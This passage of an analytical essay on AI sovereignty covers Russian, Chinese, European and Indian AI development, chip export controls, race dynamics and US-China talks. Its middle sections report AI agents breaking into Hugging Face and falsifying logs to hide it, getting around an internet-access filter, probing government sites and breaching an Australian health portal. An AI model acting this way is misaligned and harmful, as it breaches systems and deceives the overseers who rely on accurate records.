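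Few companies could meet such conditions. One specialist told Kommersant in August that the criteria then planned for national models would exclude about 90 per cent of Russian firms making AI products. Natalya Kasperskaya, who heads the software company InfoWatch, said the law would entrench a monopoly of Sber and Yandex. The digital minister, Maksut Shadaev, promises competition between "at least two" sovereign models and expects the first candidates in spring 2027.

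### What Russian models are made of

A developer who trains a model from scratch starts with random parameters and adjusts them over trillions of words. Yandex says in its documentation, quoted in bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026), that it instead started Alice AI with the finished parameters of Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model, and that this took about a tenth of the time. T-Bank, another large Russian developer, says that starting from an existing model cuts the cost by up to 90 per cent. Novaya Gazeta Europe, a newspaper in exile, tested five leading Russian models and concluded that four of them started from Qwen.

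The exception was GigaChat, which Sber says it trained from scratch, though its developers have acknowledged taking inspiration from DeepSeek V3. That is much less dependence than Yandex's, because laboratories everywhere borrow from each other's published designs, and Sber still had to train its own model. An industry source told the Russian news outlet RBC that Sber's model would probably count as sovereign and Yandex's as national.

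A "national" Russian model can therefore start with parameters that Alibaba trained in China, where regulators test chatbots for core socialist values. Dugin, who wants a Russian intellect behind Russian AI, could fairly object to this. But Yandex has a good practical reason to use Alibaba's parameters, because it gets most of the benefit of Alibaba's computers without the risk that someone will cut off its access to them.

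Anton Frolov, who runs Sber's work on generative AI, says that adapting someone else's model often damages what it has learned, and that its owner may stop publishing new versions. According to CNews, he concludes that only training from scratch gives Russia real technological sovereignty. He has a commercial interest in saying so, since Sber is the company that does this, but the owners of free Chinese models could indeed stop publishing new versions.

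Frolov does not extend this independence to data. Most of the world's information is in English, he says, and refusing to use it would be self-defeating. Sber instead gives Russian texts extra weight in training. Without this, a model asked to draw Winnie-the-Pooh may produce the Disney bear instead of the one from the Soviet cartoon.

Data is probably the layer where Russia can do most for itself. Researchers at ITMO University in St Petersburg estimate that the Russian-language internet is 10 to 20 times smaller than the world's total, and much of it is duplicated or poor. But they think a good multilingual model needs only 5 to 30 per cent Russian text, according to Inc. Russia. On a test of 14,000 questions about Russia, Russian models took the first six places at the start of 2026. This is an advantage for schools and government offices, though the test is a poor guide to the models'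 ability in mathematics or programming. According to 72news, the government also plans to digitise more than two billion scientific and technical items for training.

### Chips, power and people

Russia is weakest in chips. Before 2022 it had two companies that designed processors, but TSMC made them in Taiwan. After the invasion of Ukraine, TSMC stopped shipping, and more than 300,000 processors from one of the companies, Baikal Electronics, were stranded in Taiwan. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* adds that Taiwan then banned exports to Russia of processors faster than 25 megahertz, a speed that desktop computers reached in the late 1980s. Chinese factories would not take the work because they feared American sanctions. Baikal hopes to have its own AI chips in about 2029 or 2030.

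Russian companies therefore buy abroad, often through intermediaries. Imports of graphics processors and other AI-related chips were 84 per cent lower in 2024 than before the war, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* (2026). That figure leaves out some shipments through third countries, but shipments by this route have also fallen, from thousands of servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026, if Novaya Gazeta Europe is right. In May 2026 Sber said it was looking for Chinese chips to run GigaChat. Chinese manufacturers serve domestic customers first, so Sber may have to wait years.

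Russia has plenty of energy but too few grid connections for data centres. Estimates of its total data centre capacity range from 1.2 to 2.6 gigawatts, while a single xAI campus near Memphis uses roughly 1 gigawatt. Utilities around Moscow, where most Russian AI developers work, are refusing to connect new sites. Russian companies also have little money for AI hardware, with combined budgets that bne IntelliNews puts at $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta planned to invest up to $725 billion in 2026, about 300 times the upper estimate for Russia, though not all of that is for AI.

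More than 100,000 technology professionals have also left Russia since 2022, according to Gateway House's *The Kremlin* (2026), an Indian study that otherwise takes a favourable view of Russian AI. Arkady Volozh, who co-founded Yandex, now runs Nebius from the Netherlands and sells computing power to Microsoft.

In *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, Kiselev (2026) blames Russia's lag in AI on weak property rights, the lack of independent courts and the absence of political competition. He recalls the historian Loren Graham telling a St Petersburg forum in 2016 that Russians wanted "the milk without the cow". These weaknesses may well explain why Volozh left. But Kiselev also argues that regimes run by a small circle are destined for technological stagnation, and China is a large exception. It has no independent courts or competing parties either, yet its AI companies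 are second only to America's. Russia's troubles seem to come more from the war, which drove away engineers and suppliers in the same year.

Russia does best at building AI applications. Gateway House reports that a state system built in Moscow to read medical images now serves 2,000 hospitals in 74 regions. Such products help patients wherever their components come from. But the first officially registered AI assistant for Russian government employees turned out to run on open-source software by American developers.

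### Moscow's reply

The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, has acknowledged that Russia lags behind the United States and China. In September 2026 Sber's chairman, German Gref, put the gap with China at about six months and blamed it entirely on a lack of computing power, Kommersant reported. He thought China was another six months behind the United States, which would leave Russia about a year behind the leaders. Shadaev estimates Russia's lag at six to eight months and says Russian models already meet the market's expectations for basic tasks, according to Prime. Neither Gref nor Shadaev is a neutral judge, and outside testers have been harsher. In Novaya Gazeta Europe's trials, GigaChat failed some fairly simple problems.

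Putin answered the point about money in November. He acknowledged that some countries spend far more, but said that Russia's intellectual resources give it a competitive advantage, Vedomosti reported. He also warned that the enormous sums invested in AI might never earn a return and that banks should remember this, according to Sputnik. This argument has some merit. If Alibaba pays to train a model and then gives it away, a poorer country can wait, download the result and spend its own money on hospitals. But that country would still depend on others for its AI, which is hard to call sovereignty.

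The Russian government's best reply is that sovereignty means control, which does not require making everything at home. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko promised that businesses could still choose the technology that suits them. Putin says he wants Russians to decide how safe their models must be and how the models behave. Sber can make those decisions for GigaChat, whoever made the chips. A French official might define sovereignty in much the same way.

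At least four countries can develop their own AI models for sensitive uses such as government and defence. Putin said in May that only three could, including Russia, but Mistral has trained its own models in France since 2023.

### Selling sovereignty abroad

Sber also offers to build sovereign models for other countries. Its first deputy chairman, Alexander Vedyakhin, told Reuters in June 2026 that there was strong demand from states in the Global South that cannot afford to develop their own. He admitted these models would at first be slower than foreign rivals and in some areas less clever, but said they would reflect traditional values. According to Kohanets in *Russia Says Its AI Lacks the Brains—but Excels at “Traditional Values”*, he also said that partners can already download GigaChat but lack the specialists to train it to avoid content their governments consider undesirable.

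A buyer's independence would depend on the contract. If a health ministry runs the model on its own computers and can retrain it, Moscow cannot switch it off. A ministry that sends its questions to a data centre in Russia would depend on a new foreign supplier, and Russian law gives the security services wide access to data. The Atlantic Council points out that the new law does not settle which arrangement a customer would get, or who would manage updates and filters. It also warns that an authoritarian buyer might ask for a model that hides opposition views or reports users who ask sensitive questions.

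A poor country can still benefit from having another supplier. If Sber, Alibaba and an American company all want a government contract, the government can ask each for a copy of the model and the right to change it. It should also ask Sber where it will get replacement chips, because export controls restrict Russia's access to them.

### China's missing layer

China has a huge home market, ample electricity, many engineers and models close to the best American ones. Its main weakness is in advanced chips. The United States has tried to preserve that weakness since October 2022, when it restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them, saying it wanted to slow China's military modernisation.

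Nvidia responded by designing chips for China that stayed within the limits, mainly by slowing the connections between them. A year later the American government changed its test to how much computing a chip packs into a given area, and restricted more equipment. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes these changes, which also extended licensing to 43 countries to stop companies from buying chips for China in other countries. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a chip Nvidia had made to comply with the first rules.

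By the time President Trump allowed sales of the H200 in December 2025, some American officials had concluded that a complete ban was helping Huawei, and that selling China older chips might slow its drive to make its own, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the strict conditions on these sales, including testing in the United States, a 25 per cent tariff and a limit of half the number of chips sold to American customers.

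By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 of these and similar chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested. Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) notes that an approval does not mean a completed sale. The Chinese government was holding purchases back. It wanted companies to buy Chinese chips and reportedly worried that the American ones had hidden vulnerabilities because they had to pass through the United States, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026).

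In November about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 AI chips were in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of chips from this generation in the previous quarter. On 17 November it announced that it had stopped shipping them but did not say why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

### Renting what you cannot buy

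Chinese companies that could not import the best chips could also rent time on them in data centres abroad, such as in Malaysia. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a lawyer's commentary, this made Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand some of the world's largest importers of AI chips. The practice was no secret, but the rules did not clearly forbid it.

The Commerce Department moved to stop this in November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that will give companies based in China, Russia and certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. If the rule works,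 it will also make it harder for Russian companies to rent access to advanced chips they cannot import.

### What have the controls achieved?

Export controls on chips have clearly held back Chinese developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Chinese companies have also rented computers abroad and asked to buy 3.4 million older chips, which they would not do if they had all the advanced chips they wanted. Gref's claim in September that Chinese companies faced practically no limits on computing power may reflect how the situation looks from Moscow, but it conflicts with Liang's account.

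The controls have not kept China from building strong models. Nobody can say how much stronger these models would be without the controls, because Chinese companies kept getting computing power by buying chips designed to comply, renting computers abroad and, in some cases, smuggling chips. The controls also gave them a reason to use chips more efficiently and gave Huawei customers it might otherwise have struggled to win. A fair test of strict controls would need several years without these gaps, and the largest started to close only in November 2026.

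China's own government makes the effect harder to measure. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, says that China had largely refused to accept the H200s even before Nvidia stopped shipping them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Part of the shortage was therefore Beijing's choice. Since it left 600,000 useful processors in a warehouse, Beijing must care a great deal about having its own chip industry and must think that its AI companies can manage in the meantime. Russia would gladly take the chips and is not in a position to refuse them.

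### Why allies want protection too

Even states that have no quarrel with Washington may worry about depending on it. The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because American officials think the chips might be diverted. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that no licence is needed if the recipient is headquartered in the United States and the required monthly reports are filed. So a Malaysian company now needs American permission to put these chips in a data centre in Johor, but Microsoft does not.

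The Malaysian company can't simply turn to Huawei either. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports that in May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere risks breaking American export rules. The same month, the department stopped enforcing President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have given 18 countries easy access to advanced chips and capped what most others could buy. Poland, a NATO member, was not one of the 18.

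Smaller cut-offs have already happened. In May 2025 the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, Karim Khan, lost access to his Microsoft email after Trump sanctioned him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court as a whole. Two months later the American company suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Rosneft, because the European Union had sanctioned the refiner. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

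Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, gave the best-known version of this argument at Davos in January 2026. He said the great powers had begun to use economic ties as weapons, and countries could no longer assume such ties benefited everyone. He argued that a middle power negotiating alone with a much stronger country does so from weakness, and ends up with "the performance of sovereignty while accepting subordination". But he also warned that countries would all be poorer if each built its own fortress, and he wanted middle powers to share the cost of protecting themselves. On AI, he said Canada was working with like-minded democracies so that they would not have to choose "between hegemons and hyperscalers" (hyperscalers are the companies that own the largest data centres).

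Carney accepted much of the Russian complaint. He said the story of a rules-based order had always been partly false, since the strongest countries exempted themselves when it suited them. But he still wanted to defend human rights and territorial integrity, including Ukraine's, and to make that defence less dependent on Washington.

Countries have a strong economic reason to cooperate, because training a model costs the same whether five million people use it or 500 million. Middle powers also have more bargaining power together. The Netherlands has ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, South Korea makes most of the memory in AI chips, and Japan supplies many of the chemicals. The US government would be more reluctant to cut off all three than to cut off one.

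Cooperation also creates some dependence. If France led the development of a European model, Estonians might only exchange an American supplier for a French one. The partners also fear different things. Poland relies on American troops to deter Russia, so its government has much more to lose than France's by annoying the White House. Still, a country inside a coalition with courts and votes has better remedies for such problems than a customer of Microsoft or Alibaba.

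### Europe and India

In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories", very large data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Together they would hold around 500,000 chips, fewer than the H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026, though the European chips should be newer. For now most such chips would have to come from Nvidia, so the plan would make Europe less dependent on American data centres but not on American processors.

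France is better placed than most countries. It exported a record 89 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, an average of about 10 gigawatts, several times what all of Russia's data centres can use. Its AI company Mistral trains its own models and publishes many of them. In 2025 Mistral announced a data centre near Paris with 18,000 of Nvidia's latest chips, and ASML became Mistral's largest shareholder. If American companies stopped serving France tomorrow, French hospitals could run Mistral's models on chips already in the country. Mistral could probably train another generation, but its models would fall further behind as the chips aged.

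India started with less. In March 2024 its government approved a five-year budget of 10,372 crore rupees, about $1.25 billion. Much of the money subsidises computing for Indian researchers and companies, who by late 2025 could rent from a pool of about 38,000 processors. The government lent one start-up, Sarvam, 4,096 H100s to train a model for Indian languages. Together these chips provide almost exactly the 4 exaflops that Russia's draft rules would require of a sovereign model. In February 2026 Sarvam presented models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters that it had trained from scratch in India.

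India is a useful comparison with Russia because both countries want models that handle their languages and culture well, and neither makes advanced chips. Unlike Russia, India was not under sanctions for invading its neighbour, so it could get the chips, and this helped the Indian company Sarvam more than any legal definition of sovereignty could have.

### How much independence has each reached?

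China comes closest to independence. If every American company left, it could still run its models, train new ones and replace its chips with Huawei's, but it would pay more and progress more slowly. Russia can run the models it has, and Sber can train new ones as long as its chips last, but Russia cannot replace the chips without foreign help. Most other Russian developers also build on Alibaba's models. Sanctions have reduced Russia's dependence on the United States mainly by increasing its dependence on China, whose companies may not give Russia priority.

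France and India cannot replace their chips either, but they can buy from more suppliers, which protects them better than a legal right to call a model sovereign. The United States could refuse them chips at any time, but it has strong reasons not to, and France has European partners that could retaliate.

The second step of the sovereigntist claim is therefore partly right. A moderately wealthy country can train a useful model and control its output, even though the best open models trail the best closed ones. But the country cannot do this alone and is unlikely to match the leaders. For most countries, having several suppliers and a copy of a good model on their own computers would be a more realistic kind of sovereignty than making everything themselves.

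A country can want to build AI without depending on its rivals and still support liberalism. Russia's law combines protection against being cut off with government control over what models generate, and Putin presents the two as one cause. Carney, the European Commission and French officials want the protection without the control. Democratic governments can be tempted by both. In March 2024 India's government told companies to get its permission before releasing untested AI models, shortly after Google's Gemini had generated an unflattering answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi. Start-ups and investors protested publicly, and two weeks later the government withdrew the requirement.

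## Do rival states speed AI up or hold it back?

If France, India, China and Russia all get the AI they want, the world will have several independent centres of AI. The third step of the sovereigntist claim is that these centres would restrain AI or redirect it. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues suggests otherwise, but it cannot show what governments and companies actually do. Their conduct in 2025 and 2026 is better evidence, because AI became visibly more dangerous in those years while the United States and China kept competing over it.

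### How to recognise a race

An AI race is competition in which each side develops AI faster, or with less care, than it would if it had no rival. Large budgets don't prove that states are racing, because companies also compete with each other. Google's managers declared a "code red" in December 2022 because of ChatGPT, which was made by OpenAI, another Californian company. Two months later Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said of Google that he wanted people to know that "we made them dance". This rivalry had nothing to do with China, and American companies would probably be building huge data centres today even if China had none.

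Secrecy is also weak evidence that rivalry between states affects AI, since laboratories hide their methods from domestic competitors as well as from foreign spies. The evidence is stronger when a government drops a safety rule and names a rival country as the reason, or when a company refuses to pause because another country would carry on. The reason may be an excuse, but if it persuades a president to abolish the rule, rivalry has still made AI development less careful.

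Similarly, we should judge restraint by how much a company or government gives up. A company that cancels a launch gives up money, and a government that delays a military programme gives up some power, but either gives up very little by agreeing to hold another meeting.

### China as a reason to hurry

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government. A few weeks later Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". In March OpenAI argued to the White House that the AI race was effectively over if Chinese developers could train on copyrighted works and American ones could not.

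The AI Action Plan followed in July, with its goal of unchallenged dominance. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, citing as a reason that the United States was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy". This is close to a textbook case of racing, because a government cited foreign rivals as a reason to attack domestic rules. Some of those laws may have been bad, but Trump treated the prospect of their slowing American AI development as an argument against them.

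American officials were still talking this way after Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying "We must stay ahead", and Trump telling reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI of any kind.

Chinese leaders seldom describe AI as a race. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that China had to become self-reliant in AI, and in October the Communist Party called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in core technologies, including chips, which the United States was restricting. But Xi also asked in April for systems to give early warning of AI's risks. On this evidence, China is hurrying mainly to reduce its dependence on the United States.

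Rivalry also slows AI down when states restrict access to chips. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that the American rule limiting Chinese access to chips in foreign data centres took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Beijing's own reluctance to let American chips in has also left Chinese developers with less computing power.

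Restricting chip sales to China makes nobody more careful, though a defender of sovereignty could count it as restraint. It also does little to slow the leading laboratories, which are American, and the chips Nvidia can't sell in China may well be sold in the United States instead. The effect on China may also be temporary. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that Trump acknowledged China will develop its own chips if the United States refuses to supply them.

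### Companies that stopped for a while

In July 2026 an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* urged slower AI development. The same month, AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The agents ran on OpenAI's models. Nearly 700 agents took part during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide what they were doing, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

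Both companies stopped some of their work. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September OpenAI paused tool use by its most capable models in all other training and testing. It said an agent had got around a filter on its internet access on 20 September, though the Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites in the summer. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks.

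These decisions meet the test of restraint because OpenAI gave up weeks of work and a product it had planned to launch in October. It did so without waiting for any Chinese laboratory to promise the same, which counts against the common argument that an American company can't stop unless China does. The pauses are much weaker evidence that a company would stop for a year. Gref thinks China is six months behind the United States, and two weeks is less than a tenth of that. OpenAI also began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest run.

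Anthropic's written policy was a poor guide to its behaviour. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor and Transformer, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Yet it paused some training that summer without any obvious lead over OpenAI. An accident seems to have influenced that decision more than the promise or its withdrawal did.

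On 12 September Dario Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the companies would coordinate how fast they advanced, and governments would then cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, but pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security.

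Amodei and Altman probably started with the evaluators because an evaluator takes up little of an AI company's time unless she finds something wrong, whereas a company that slows down alone may lose customers. A joint slowdown would spread that loss across the companies, but American competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less. The companies would therefore probably need the government's permission to take Amodei's second step, but two days after his essay Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

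### What the governments agreed

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Good auditors might well catch a dangerous experiment early, but none of the three promises limits how fast a company may train its models. A few days before the signing, Trump had said that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

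In May 2026, after Trump visited Beijing, China's foreign ministry said the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI (SCMP, 2026). CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted at the time that the United States had issued no similar statement. The first round took place in September, during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). After Xi visited Washington later that month, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for the two governments to warn each other about serious incidents.

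Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) quotes China's foreign ministry calling the UN the main channel for AI governance, so China did not present talks with the United States as a substitute for wider rules. This position fits WAICO's purpose better than an exclusive arrangement between the two countries would. It also lets China talk to the United States as an equal while assuring other countries that they are not excluded.

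The United States and China need to agree on which incidents to report through the warning channel. Berkowitz pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that neither side had said what would count. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely example was an AI agent getting into computers in either country without permission. He added that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents to them. California has such a law, but it gives developers 15 days to report unless lives are in immediate danger, and a hacking agent could reach computers across the Pacific in less than a second.

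Governments have solved a similar problem before. After the reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation. Within five months, states adopted a convention that requires them to notify other countries of an accident whose fallout may cross a border. Sweden could detect the radiation whatever Moscow said, but the victim of an AI intrusion may find it much harder to tell where it came from, so the channel depends more on governments being honest.

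Bessent set out a fuller agenda on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Gilad Abiri (2026), in a column for Caixin, suggested that they also discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. That would bring the talks much closer to limiting the speed of AI development, because required tests take time.

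When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi asked for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump rejected any "globalist" regulation, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no breakthrough. The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

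This would be broader than Biden and Xi's 2024 agreement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the new agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks, and Bessent didn't say which actions are "major". Meanwhile, Frudd reports that the Pentagon has announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones. An army can buy thousands of autonomous drones and still claim human control because a general approved the operation.

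The two governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. Ten days before that date, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither side had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert.

So far, companies have slowed some of their own work, while governments have slowed only China's supply of chips. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most that present relations allow, because China is near enough to believe it can catch up. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 may be a more hopeful precedent. They signed their first treaty limiting nuclear missiles nine years later, after building thousands more.

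### Does the political system matter?

The evidence doesn't clearly show that either democracies or China are more careful with AI. At the Paris summit in 2025, China signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI that the United States and Britain refused to sign. The European Union, which has some of the strictest rules, postponed its requirements for high-risk AI in 2026. China has detailed rules on what chatbots say, but it also wants AI agents and smart devices in use almost everywhere by 2030.

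Political systems differ more in what people find out. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI had worked out that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI and two outside research groups later published reports on it, and a senator opened an investigation. VOA reports that in November Yassamin Ansari, a member of Congress, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. All this gave voters and competitors a good idea of what had gone wrong, but it didn't stop any company from training a model.

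The American government is worse at stopping dangerous AI development. No law lets the president simply order a company to end a training run because it looks dangerous. This leaves the decision to a few executives, who also have investors to satisfy. Accountability in the United States mostly comes after the harm, through lawsuits, hearings and newspapers, which works tolerably well for a website breach but would be useless after an accident that killed everyone.

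The Chinese government can halt an industry. In July 2021 it banned companies from making a profit by tutoring schoolchildren in core subjects, and a business worth tens of billions of dollars collapsed within weeks. If Xi became convinced that a training run threatened the Party, he could probably end it in a day. But somebody would have to tell him about the threat, and an engineer in Hangzhou whose model had started to deceive its testers might be afraid to report it. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new disease.

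Every pause described above took place in an American company. A Chinese laboratory might have paused too without telling anyone. Secrecy makes even a real pause less effective, because rivals abroad can't be reassured by it or respond to it if they don't know about it.

Putin could stop Sber's AI work as easily as Xi could stop DeepSeek's, but he has shown no wish to, and Russia has no frontier model to pause. Its government complains the most openly about dangerous Western AI, but its choices about weapons show that it is one of the least willing to accept limits on its own AI. In December 2024 Russia was one of three countries that voted against a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, while 166 voted for it. Russian diplomats say existing law is enough. A Russian journalist who reported that such a weapon had killed the wrong people in Ukraine could go to prison for up to 15 years for spreading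 false information about the army.

### The treaty that Moscow signed and broke

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, without asking for anything in return. His advisers thought these weapons added little for a country that already had nuclear ones, and that American success with them might encourage poorer states to build their own. The army destroyed its stocks over the next few years, and part of its main laboratory, in Maryland, became a centre for cancer research.

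The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. It bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A state that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Around the time it ratified the treaty, the Soviet Union greatly expanded its secret programme. In 1973 and 1974 it set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical business. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people living downwind. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took away hospital records. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain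 in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

On the face of it, this is about the strongest evidence a single case could give against the third step. The Soviet Union, which defined itself against the West, sped up its biological weapons programme after its rival had really stopped. Fear was part of the reason. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later recalled that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon. The former American diplomat Raymond Garthoff has written that American intelligence had fed Moscow false information suggesting that the United States had a secret programme. If he is right, American deception contributed to the Soviet speed-up.

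The American record was flawed too. The CIA disobeyed Nixon and kept about 11 grams of shellfish poison, but a Senate committee exposed this in public hearings in 1975. Exposing the Soviet programme took a defector and the collapse of the state. This supports the view that open societies are easier to trust in a treaty, but only within limits. The American government had built the atomic bomb with money from Congress, most of whose members did not know what the money was for.

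The comparison with AI is useful but limited. Nixon could give up biological weapons because losing that arms race would have done the United States little harm. If AI is as decisive as Aschenbrenner believes, an American president who stopped developing it alone would be taking a far greater risk. Halting AI development would also disappoint many more people, because businesses want better AI, while few people had any use for biological weapons.

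The data centres that train frontier models are also harder to hide than the Soviet programme, which could operate in buildings that looked like vaccine factories. But research on better training methods may be as easy to hide as the Soviet work was. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI resembles the convention most closely, because a drone that waits for a person's approval looks the same as one that doesn't, and a software update could turn the first into the second overnight. Without a way to check, each army has the same reason to doubt the other that Alibek had to doubt Nixon.

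### An intruder from a friendly country

In 2026 Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, VOA reports. This was not an attack in the ordinary sense, since the agent belonged to a company from the United States, Australia's ally since 1951. OpenAI's agents had also got into American government sites, according to Veja, so the breach does not look like a plot against a foreign country.

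If a Chinese company's agent had done the same thing, Australian ministers would probably have called it a cyberattack and summoned the ambassador, even though no more control over the data would have been lost. National sovereignty includes deciding who may enter a state's computer systems, and a friendly country's software can violate that authority as easily as an enemy's.

An agent can break into the portal of a country that has never bought anything from OpenAI, so dependence on American technology wasn't the problem here, though Putin could cite the case as proof that this technology endangers everyone who depends on it. An Australian model trained on Australian data wouldn't have kept the agent out, and neither would a more multipolar world. If Sber, Alibaba and a dozen other companies all ran agents like these, Australia would face more possible intruders.

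International law gives Australia only modest help. A state is responsible for a private company's actions mainly when it directs or controls them, although it must not knowingly let people use its territory to harm other states. There is no sign that the American government knew about the breach beforehand. Australian hacking offences generally require proof that a person meant to get in without permission, and it isn't obvious who that person would be when an AI agent chose how to get in.

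Australia wouldn't have been warned through the new channel between the United States and China either, since it connects only those two countries, which have the most powerful AI. Australia would have been safer if OpenAI had contained its agents, but the rules on containment come mainly from the US federal government and California, where Australians can't vote. Australia could still require companies that sell AI there to report such incidents promptly. The European Union already requires developers of the most capable models, including American companies that want European customers, to report serious incidents.

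## Could one power's lead in AI settle the world's political order for good?

OpenAI's agent got into an Australian government portal, apparently without anyone intending it. A government with far better agents could enter every other government's computers on purpose, and if nobody could stop it, other states would be only formally sovereign. The fourth step of the sovereigntist claim is that this dominance would be permanent. For that to happen, one country would have to get so far ahead in AI that it could dominate all the others, and AI would then have to keep its political order from ever changing. There is a surprisingly good theoretical argument that AI could preserve a political order this way, but the evidence on how AI spreads counts against one country getting that far ahead.

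### What has ended regimes before

Francisco Franco ruled Spain for 36 years, chose Prince Juan Carlos as his successor, and said he was leaving everything "tied up, and well tied". He died in November 1975. By the end of 1978 the new king and a prime minister from Franco's own movement had given Spain free elections and a democratic constitution.

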